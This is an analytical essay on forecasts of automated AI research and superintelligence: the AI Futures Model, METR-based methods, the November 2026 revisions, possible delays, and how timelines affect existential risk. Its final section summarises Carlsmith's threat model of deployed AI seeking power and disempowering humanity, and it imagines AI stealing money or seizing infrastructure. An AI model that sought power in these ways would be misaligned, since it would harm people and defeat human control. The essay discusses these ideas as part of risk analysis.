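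The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. It estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks, a much smaller gap than the one Naam found. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, or about 17 months of progress at the faster rate. Predictions of automated research based on the trend therefore depend on which of these kinds of task research most resembles.

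### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model uses the time-horizon trend to predict when the first of three milestones will arrive. That first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which can do nearly any kind of cognitive work at least as well as the leading human experts in that field.

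A company could pass the first two milestones while people still did useful work there, because both definitions compare having only AI with having only people. TED-AI falls slightly short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because it only has to match the best people in each field, not greatly exceed them.

In the first stage of the model, AI takes over coding. The original version extends METR's trend to whatever horizon the forecaster thinks an automated coder (AC) would need. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips, investment and staff, which would delay the AC. It also adjusts for AI's help with research and for each doubling of the horizon being easier than the last, both of which would bring the AC forward.

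In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. An automated coder (AC) speeds up the programming of experiments but not the choice of which ones to run. How soon a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) follows depends on how good AI's research taste is when the AC arrives, how fast it improves, and how much the faster coding helps when computation for experiments is scarce.

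In the third stage, AI does all the research, and the feedback between better AI and faster research either sustains itself or fades. In the fastest simulations, superintelligence follows a SAR within months. In August 2026 the model began to include the time it takes to train a new AI with each improved algorithm, which made the fastest intelligence explosions less likely.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

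The time-horizon method depends on a guess about what horizon an AC would have, and changing that guess can move the forecast date a long way. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their forecasts forward in April in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo lowered his required horizon from three years to one, measured at 80% success, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The best 80% result that spring was 1.5 hours. Reaching the required horizon from there would take 12 doublings over five and a half years under his old guesses, and just over 10 doublings over three and a half years under his new ones. About a third of that two-year difference comes from the lower requirement, which was a matter of judgement.

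Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other methods in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The one they prefer extrapolates coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an AC would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

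The current uplift is uncertain, but the result isn't very sensitive to it. If uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range METR found in an experiment, the same calculation would give May 2029. The doubling time is a bigger problem because it relies heavily on surveys of Anthropic's staff. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos had been unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. If the staff became more prone to exaggerate over that period, even five months could be too short.

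The remaining method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points that the best models gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group extends that relationship to the revenue it would expect of a company with an AC. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the method leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as companies using more of their chips to serve customers. It is also hard to estimate how much money a company would be making when it automated coding.

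All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But their agreement is only weak support, because he chose the inputs for each method himself. Although he didn't calculate the dates beforehand, the group admits that its members may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. They also adjust the model's output by hand. Brendan Halstead, for example, lowered the chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60% because the model's forecast seemed overconfident.

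### How the dates have moved

The group became famous for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent within about two and a half years. The table shows the forecasts since then, including those of Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*.

| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
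| April 2025 | Authors of *AI 2027* | AGI | Most likely year 2027, medians somewhat later |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Median 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | AC | Median late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | AC | Median mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Median mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | AC | Median mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC | Median November 2027 |
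| August 2026 | Halstead | AC | Median January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | AC | Median January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update | SAR | Likely during 2027 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable. A superhuman coder is somewhat more capable than an AC. The August forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Before August the group hadn't settled whether its dates allowed for government intervention, so excluding it could explain part of the change since April.

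The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped build the same model and had seen much the same evidence, but their 90% dates were forty years apart. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an AC by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070, while Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030.

Journalists have often misread the revisions. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described the December 2025 update as a delay of about three years because it compared the most likely year in the old forecast with later dates in the new one. If a forecaster's most likely year is 2032 and her median is 2045, comparing the two could suggest a 13-year delay even if her forecast hadn't changed. Lifland's median for automated coding had moved by about two years, from 2030 to mid-2032. The article itself quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the group's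 timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published".

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was never the even-odds date for all its authors. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034 in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

### The November revision

METR's report led the group to revise its forecasts within days. The group inferred from METR's estimates that AI was making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. The group also judged in August that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. It now calculates that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of that scenario.

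Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
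| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that feedback in software alone is strong enough | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these methods rely on information from Anthropic, either directly or through METR, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent estimates would be. If METR has overestimated how much AI helps at Anthropic, several of the dates are too early. But the straight-line estimates leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make their dates too late.

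To get the February date, the group again ran the model many times with different inputs, and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In half of those runs, a SAR arrives by February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates were later, because AI improved more slowly in the remaining runs.

All the authors now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts imply a very short gap between the milestones. TED-AI would have to be able to do AI research, so it can hardly arrive before a SAR. An author who gave a SAR a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and TED-AI a 50% chance, would therefore have to expect that by then TED-AI will have arrived in about 71% of the cases where a SAR has. That expectation depends on the model's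 third stage, which has the least evidence behind it.

### What the revision says about the method

In August, Lifland gave even odds of an AC by January 2030. Twelve weeks later, he thought that a SAR, which is harder to build, would probably arrive by the end of 2027. Forecasters should change their minds when good evidence arrives, and the group deserves credit for publishing numbers precise enough to be proved wrong. But a model that assigns a probability of less than 4% to something that then seems to happen has probably left out something important.

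Suppose a reader in August thought the model was 80% likely to be roughly right, and gave the other 20% to a rival model that put the chance of such a speed-up at 30%. If METR's estimate is accurate, her confidence in the first model should have fallen to about 35%. She also has reason to be wary of the February date, because it comes from the few runs of that model that happened to match the estimate. Those runs may match for the wrong reasons and predict later progress badly. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, and most give later dates.

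The group lengthened its forecasts in December 2025 mainly because it changed its model, not because of new evidence. The new model assumed less help from AI before full automation, which moved its date for automated coding three to five years later. METR's report suggests that AI helped more than the new model assumed. Lifland had also moved his own dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, but the mistake that mattered seems to have made the model's dates too late, not too early.

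The group doesn't yet know whether the model's inputs or its structure caused the error, and it calls its analysis highly preliminary, so its forecasts could change a lot again. For example, if Anthropic's promised analysis showed that AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2, the group would lose much of its reason for the November revision. The forecasts are at least easy to test because their dates are near. If no SAR exists by the end of 2028, most of the estimates in the table will have been wrong.

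### Other forecasts from late 2026

The AI researcher Paul Christiano said in November that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He means AI much better than humans at almost everything, which people would have very little chance of controlling. His figure is just below the group's 35–65% range for TED-AI, but it is for more capable AI and a slightly earlier deadline.

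Christiano's view carries some weight because he was known for arguing that AI would take off slowly, and he says his most obvious past mistake was to expect slower progress. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made ChatGPT possible. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and leads the Alignment Research Center, which works on making advanced AI safe (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). An early date makes his safety work seem more urgent, but the slowdown he calls for would hardly help OpenAI's business.

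AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science changed his mind, as did the evidence from METR and Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites much the same evidence. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. His definition is nearly the same as TED-AI's.

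Patel argues that AI does well in mathematics because it is persistent and can connect ideas from many fields, and that AI research rewards those strengths even more. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants a training method that works. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers built on existing ideas to design it and published it in 2017, but an AI researcher he knows thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier.

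The comparison is weaker for checking results. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but a company may have to train a very large model to find out whether a training method works at full scale. Christiano likewise describes machine learning as "messier" than mathematics and more limited by computation in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He still expects similar gains, partly because companies are putting much more money into automating machine learning.

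Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, which mostly confirmed what the companies had already said about themselves. If he is right, the cluster of earlier dates in November came from many people responding to one report, and shouldn't count as several independent reasons to expect superintelligence soon.

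By April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic went further and predicted that "powerful AI", which Dario Amodei has described as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* set out what would have to happen before then for the prediction to come true, and concluded that it probably wouldn't.

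In an interview in early 2026, Amodei gave a 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and thought it might take only one or two. Company leaders need investors to believe in rapid progress, but how much they spend is some evidence of whether they believe in it themselves. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that Anthropic's actions do not fully match this optimism. Mowshowitz adds that a company growing tenfold a year can ruin itself by expanding too soon, so cautious spending doesn't prove that Amodei doubts his forecast.

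The dates changed little in the rest of November. Patel repeated his forecast on 24 November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Three days later he published a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Patel writes in the introduction that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo was more cautious. He said full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not" that year and might instead come in 2028 or 2029.

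Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI will improve itself explosively over the next three years using roughly the computing power companies already have. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil thinks the evidence for such strong feedback is too weak, and his median date for full automation is 2040. That is still about ten years earlier than the median AGI date among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, and it leaves sixty years for superintelligence to follow this century.

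## What could delay superintelligence for decades or past 2100?

Any serious obstacle that turns up soon would keep superintelligence from arriving within a few years, but only one that lasts for decades could keep it from arriving this century. The possible obstacles would last for very different lengths of time. Companies could run short of chips and money, today's methods might be unable to produce some necessary ability, machines might face a limit in principle, or people could stop building superintelligence.

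### Chips, power and money

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that developers have been increasing the computation in their largest training runs four- or fivefold a year. Few technologies have grown so fast. At their peaks, mobile phone adoption doubled each year and solar capacity grew 1.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*.

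The table shows how long a thousandfold increase takes at different growth rates (the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor). The last column also includes better algorithms, assuming they make the same computation three times as effective each year.

| Yearly growth in training computation | Years for a thousandfold increase | Years if algorithms also improve threefold a year |
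|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 4-fold | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 2.5-fold | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| 1.5-fold | 17.0 | 4.6 |

If growth fell from fivefold to solar power's 1.5-fold, an increase that now takes about 4 years would take about 17.

The leading companies' computation has so far grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips because they have taken a larger share of that supply. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15–20% of the world's AI computation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they quadruple their computation every year while the world's total triples, their share will rise from 20% to about 80% in five years. After that, they can grow hardly any faster than the total. To keep quadrupling their computation, world spending on AI chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year, even with chips continuing to improve in value for money. That spending was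 already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. If it doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass today's entire world output in 2034. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

The companies that own most of the data centres may also soon be unable to pay for new ones from their operations alone. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to cover the difference with savings, loans or money from investors.

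Larger projects also take longer. A company can rent a few hundred chips within days, but a data centre usually takes one to two years to build and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, which would push a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035. Builders can sometimes go much faster. For example, Elon Musk's xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

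Toby Ord expects a "kink in the curve" around 2030 for similar reasons. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he explains that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could quickly increase its output of AI chips by making fewer chips for phones, but it can't quickly build ten copies of all its factories.

Electricity might run short before chips do. In 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Epoch AI thought companies could probably get the chips and the money, but was less sure about the power.

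The leading companies show little sign of slowing down yet. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that by November, Anthropic's spending on computation was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The lead-time estimate had assumed 2.2-fold growth at OpenAI. The world's supply is growing more slowly. Epoch AI reports that the computing power chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. We would expect this gap if the leading companies were still taking a larger share of the world's supply, which they can do only up to a limit.

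Ord also expects extra computation to improve models less than it used to. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he predicted a slight slowdown that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Developers had made rapid gains by scaling up reinforcement learning, but he saw room for only about two more tenfold increases. His prediction for 2026 looks wrong for Anthropic, whose pace METR thinks roughly doubled, but he was more confident about 2027. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computation. At that rate, a thousandfold increase reduces the error by only 29%. However, small reductions in error have often come with large gains in what models can do.

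Better algorithms are the best answer to these worries. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* points out that even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy, algorithms that improve threefold a year and hardware that improves 1.4-fold would multiply effective computation by ten every 1.6 years. But a chip shortage would limit experiments, which would probably slow algorithmic progress too. If algorithms also improved only 1.5-fold a year, the last figure in the table would be 8.5 years instead of 4.6.

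Limits on inputs are a serious reason to doubt the near-term forecasts. In an episode on the case for AGI by 2030, 80,000 Hours concludes that, roughly, either AGI arrives by around then or progress slows significantly. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that after 2027–2029, repeating the scaling of the six or so years after ChatGPT could take 20 to 25 years.

A shortage of inputs is a much smaller threat to the claim that superintelligence will arrive this century, because even slow growth compounds over decades. If computation grew only 1.5-fold a year from 2031 to 2100, it would increase about two-trillionfold, and even 1.2-fold growth would increase it about 350,000-fold. A shortage could delay superintelligence past 2100 only if growth nearly stopped while AI was still far from human ability.

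### Abilities that AI still lacks

More computation helps only if developers know how to turn it into the abilities that superintelligence requires. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that training on text doesn't give a system a good enough model of the physical world to plan in it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stresses that language models are unreliable and make mistakes that no competent person would. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, partly because AI agents couldn't keep learning from their work.

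In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord gives a reason why such gaps might last. Reasoning models became good at mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. The model tries a problem many times, and training reinforces whatever worked. Most other work has no such check. To learn to run a café profitably this way, an AI would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Simulations, or experience pooled from many copies of the AI, could reduce that number, but nobody has much theory about how to reach superhuman skill without checkable answers.

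Results from 2026 weaken some of these criticisms more than others. OpenAI's agents became much more reliable between March and October, but they still failed about two-thirds of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Ord expects at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation with the best models.

AI has done better at creative work than many critics expected. It disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane, and did so by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. Ord finds this impressive, but adds that AI hasn't yet shown that it can choose interesting questions or invent a new field, as Claude Shannon did with information theory.

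Learning on the job may be the largest remaining gap between AI models and people. GPT-5 was very bad at storing long-term memories. Newer models' successes don't show whether this has changed, because a model could write a proof or a program without being able to get steadily better at a job over months, as a new employee does.

Nobody knows how many gaps remain in AI's abilities. Ord told 80,000 Hours that he used to think AI was about one benchmark away from its goal, and now wonders whether there could be ten more. *Comments on AI 2027* similarly criticizes forecasters who list the missing skills and estimate how long each will take, because people tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. In a debate described in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Ege Erdil expected AI's common sense and ability to act independently to lag well behind its knowledge. Matthew Barnett,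 then his colleague at Epoch AI, thought more computation and training by trial and error might close the remaining gaps fairly quickly.

Even some sceptics have moved their dates earlier. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses Erdil as an example of someone with long timelines because his median date for fully automating remote work was 2045. In November, he gave 2040 as his date for full automation.

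Counting missing pieces can also make the delay look too long. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of many required steps. A commenter asked why its 60% chance of finding the right algorithms had to be multiplied by ten other factors, when some of them seemed to cover the same difficulties. The result is extremely sensitive to these guesses. Eleven steps at 65% each give 0.9% overall, but eleven at 90% each give 31%. The steps also share causes, so success at one makes success at the others more likely.

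If superintelligence requires a breakthrough that no one has made yet, its chance of arriving soon falls far more than its chance of arriving by 2100. Suppose it needs one new idea, and researchers have a 3% chance of finding it each year. They would have an 11% chance of finding it by the end of 2030 and a 90% chance by the end of 2100. At 1% a year, the chances would be 4% and 52%. If superintelligence needed two such ideas, each with a 1% chance per year, the chance of having both by the end of 2100 would be about 28%. The forecast that superintelligence will arrive this century is therefore at risk if today's methods lack several hard ideas, but not if they lack just one that thousands of well-funded researchers are likely to find.

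Ord's median date for "transformative AI" is 2038. He describes such AI as "somewhere towards superintelligence" and able to take over the world if it wanted to. He also takes delay very seriously, and his 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred.

Ord also describes a delay that could come after an AI becomes extraordinarily intelligent inside a data centre. It would still lack practical experience, like the best graduate in the world applying for a first job, and running more copies wouldn't give it experience of a business cycle that hasn't happened yet. He thinks senior-level competence might take another six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Whether this delays superintelligence depends on the definition. If "much smarter" refers to the ability to learn and reason, the AI would already qualify, but if it refers to performance in practically every field,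 some fields could take until the 2040s or later.

### Limits in principle

Some critics argue that superintelligence can never be built. If they are right, both the near-term forecasts and the claim that it will arrive this century are wrong.

In 2024, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that nobody can produce human-like AI by training on examples in any practical amount of time, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) sets out their argument and disputes it. Van Rooij and colleagues imagine a source of examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The task is to find a program, within a fixed length limit, that chooses suitable behaviour more often than random guessing would. The program's advantage over guessing may shrink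 as situations become more complex, but not too quickly. They argue that anyone who could do this efficiently for every source of examples could also solve another problem that is known to be intractable.

The proof's weak point is the phrase "every source of examples", because some sources are much harder to learn from than others. Nobody can learn to break a good cipher just by looking at coded messages, but human behaviour is full of regularities, and phones have been guessing the next word of people's messages for years. *Barriers* objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the examples, and that it ignores the built-in tendencies that make a given learning method good at some patterns and bad at others. To repair the proof, someone would also have to define "human-like" precisely. The theorem is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so it sets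 no limit on what a machine can do with situations of the size that people face.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because it would require modelling systems that mathematics can't adequately model. It rejects the common reply that brains are physical, physical systems are computable, and so a computer can do anything a brain does. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because a process can follow physical laws and still be too complicated to simulate. But AI developers train a system until it performs well, without needing equations for a brain. Systems built this way already prove theorems, even though nobody has a mathematical model of a mathematician. Until someone explains why this approach will stop working before it reaches human level, the argument justifies some probability that superintelligence never arrives, but not a large one.

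The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think AI could be as important as electricity, but they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" (quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*). They think human intelligence is special because people use tools, including AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help. They would rather ask how much power AI gives anyone to change the world.

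This is a fair criticism of any definition that compares AI with people who have the latest AI, which is why Genewein and colleagues limited the experts in their definition to technology available in 2010. Bostrom's 1998 definition avoids the problem by comparing the machine with human brains. A machine could meet it even if a human working with that machine did slightly better. If the human eventually contributed nothing, it would make little practical difference whether we called the pair or the machine superintelligent.

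Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some tasks have a ceiling close to human performance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Some tasks must have a ceiling, since if all the available evidence makes an election a 60–40 contest, no forecaster, however intelligent, can do better than to say 60%. But few human forecasters reach that limit, and it is hard to see a similar limit in engineering or medicine, where the best solutions may be far beyond anything people have found. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says both predictions have already been falsified or soon will be, but that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about how little the job market will have changed by 2035.

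Much of their case concerns the slow spread of technology, but superintelligence could arrive early even if few people use it. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* notes that Narayanan has described a not-too-distant future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. Someone who expects that disagrees with the forecasters mainly about control, adoption and vocabulary, and much less about what AI will be able to do.

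### War, collapse and deliberate delay

Superintelligence could also be delayed if people become unable or unwilling to keep working towards it. A war over Taiwan could destroy the factories that make most of the world's best chips, and replacing even one takes four to five years. A financial crash could scare off the investors needed to fund the next data centres. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that current trends will continue until 2030, but lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons they might not.

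Any of these could delay superintelligence past 2028, but delaying it past 2100 is much harder because economies usually recover from wars and depressions within a decade or two. War can also speed up technology, as it did for computers in the 1940s. To prevent superintelligence this century, a disaster would have to destroy the ability to make advanced chips and keep people from rebuilding it for generations.

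A deliberate ban could last longer. Ord gives at least a 10% chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2040 because people choose not to build it, perhaps under a treaty. He points out that societies sometimes reject technologies. Many intellectuals around 1900 expected people to breed or engineer genetically superior humans as soon as they could, but today almost no scientist wants to. He expects agreement to become easier as the dangers of AI become clearer.

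A ban would be hard to sustain for that long. If it begins at the end of 2030 and has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it has only about a 12% chance of surviving until the end of 2100. If the yearly chance of collapse is 1%, its chance of surviving is about 50%. The risk of collapse might fall over time as the ban came to seem normal, or rise as the banned technology became cheaper. If researchers kept making algorithms three times as efficient each year, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $170,000 after ten years. A ban that limited only the largest training runs would therefore need frequent tightening, and a lasting ban would probably have to restrict research as well.

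The near-term forecasts from the AI Futures Project (its November dates) and Christiano (a one-in-three chance) both assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Ord says one of the most common mistakes about timelines is confusing what *could* happen with what *will* happen.

Multiplying a conditional forecast by the chance that no slowdown occurs doesn't necessarily fix the mistake. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, superintelligence will arrive by 2030 unless people stop it, and if it is slow, superintelligence won't arrive by then anyway. Fast progress alarms people, so they stop it in half of the fast cases but intervene in only a tenth of the slow ones. Out of 100 cases:

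| | People intervene | Nobody intervenes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Slow progress | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Suppose that, out of 100 cases, superintelligence would be feasible by 2030 in 50, and people intervene to slow it down in 30. It arrives by then in 25 of the 70 cases without intervention, so its chance of arriving is 36% if nobody intervenes and 25% overall. A forecaster could honestly publish 50%, 36% or 25%, depending on what she meant by "if nobody slows down". Multiplying the 50% chance of feasibility by the 70% chance of no intervention gives 35%, which overstates the overall chance because most interventions happen in cases where superintelligence would otherwise have arrived.

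If governments agree on a strict treaty in 2027 and no superintelligence exists by 2035, the conditional forecasts, which assume that nobody intervenes, will be untested rather than wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did not make that assumption when it gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, so its figure should already include the chance of treaties, wars and crashes. Lowering the figure to allow for them would count them twice.

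## How should the expected date affect priorities in reducing existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The risk from AI over some period is the chance that dangerous AI arrives in that period multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. The expected date directly affects the first probability and can affect the second. It also determines which kinds of safety work have time to produce useful results.

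### From a date to a risk

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, chose 2070 as his deadline and split the risk into six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. Developers will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI that outperforms the best humans at some powerful skills (such as science or strategy), makes plans, and understands what it could achieve by gaining power over people.
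2. They will have strong incentives to build and deploy it.
3. It will be much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that does so but still looks attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
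6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for the six premises and got about 5%. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%.

The arrival date affects Carlsmith's estimate through the first premise, which he thought more likely than not to come true by 2070, according to *Summary: "Existential risk from power-seeking AI" by Joseph Carlsmith*. Since his total was 5%, the other five premises together must have had a probability below 10% (5% divided by more than 50%). Even if he had become certain of arrival by 2070, his total would have stayed below 10%. Earlier dates alone therefore can't explain his revision, and he must also have become more worried about what happens after arrival. The first premise also requires less than superintelligence, because the AI has to beat people only at some tasks. The danger he describes would therefore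 probably start before the date forecast for superintelligence.

One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought the report's 5% risk estimate was far too low, because it implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* argues that the report's six steps may push estimates down because they list what must go wrong, instead of what must go right for humanity to reach safety. Someone who thinks five things must all go right, and gives each a 90% chance, gets a 41% chance of failure, far above 5%. Both ways of dividing the problem are reasonable, but a forecaster who gets such different answers from them should not trust either answer.

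In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the twenty-first century at about 10%, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reports. If dangerous AI had a 50% chance of arriving in that time, his figure would imply a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrived. If the chance of arrival were 80% instead, and that 20% stayed the same, the risk for the century would rise to 16%.

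Surveys have asked researchers how dangerous human-level AI would be if it arrived. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's poll gave, on average, an 18% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe, while the median answer in the 2016 survey was a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If the chance of arrival this century is 80%, the chances of these outcomes are about 14% and 4%. Part of the gap comes from comparing an average with a median. Still, for anyone who already thinks arrival by 2100 is more likely than not, more certainty about arrival can at most double their estimate of the risk, while estimates of the danger given arrival differ by more than that.

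### Why an early arrival may be more dangerous

Carlsmith expects people to learn from early failures. If AI systems steal money or seize infrastructure, companies may recall products, governments may pass laws, and developers may adopt stricter standards. He compares this to the nuclear accidents that led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors. When AI's capabilities rise very fast, people have less time to notice and respond to such failures, and a lead of a few months gives a developer a much larger advantage over its rivals.

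That argument is about how fast AI improves rather than when superintelligence arrives. A gradual rise that ended in superintelligence in 2035 could give more warning than a sudden jump in 2060. In practice, speed and date are linked, because most forecasts of superintelligence within a few years rely on AI speeding up its own development.

An early arrival leaves fewer years for safety research and for governments to prepare, but a late arrival has dangers too. In his essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord imagines that by 2035 export controls might have pushed China into building a leading chip industry, and that people who warned about AI might have lost influence because nothing drastic had happened. Current safety research is also more likely to apply to an AI built in 2028 than to one built in 2060 by unknown methods.

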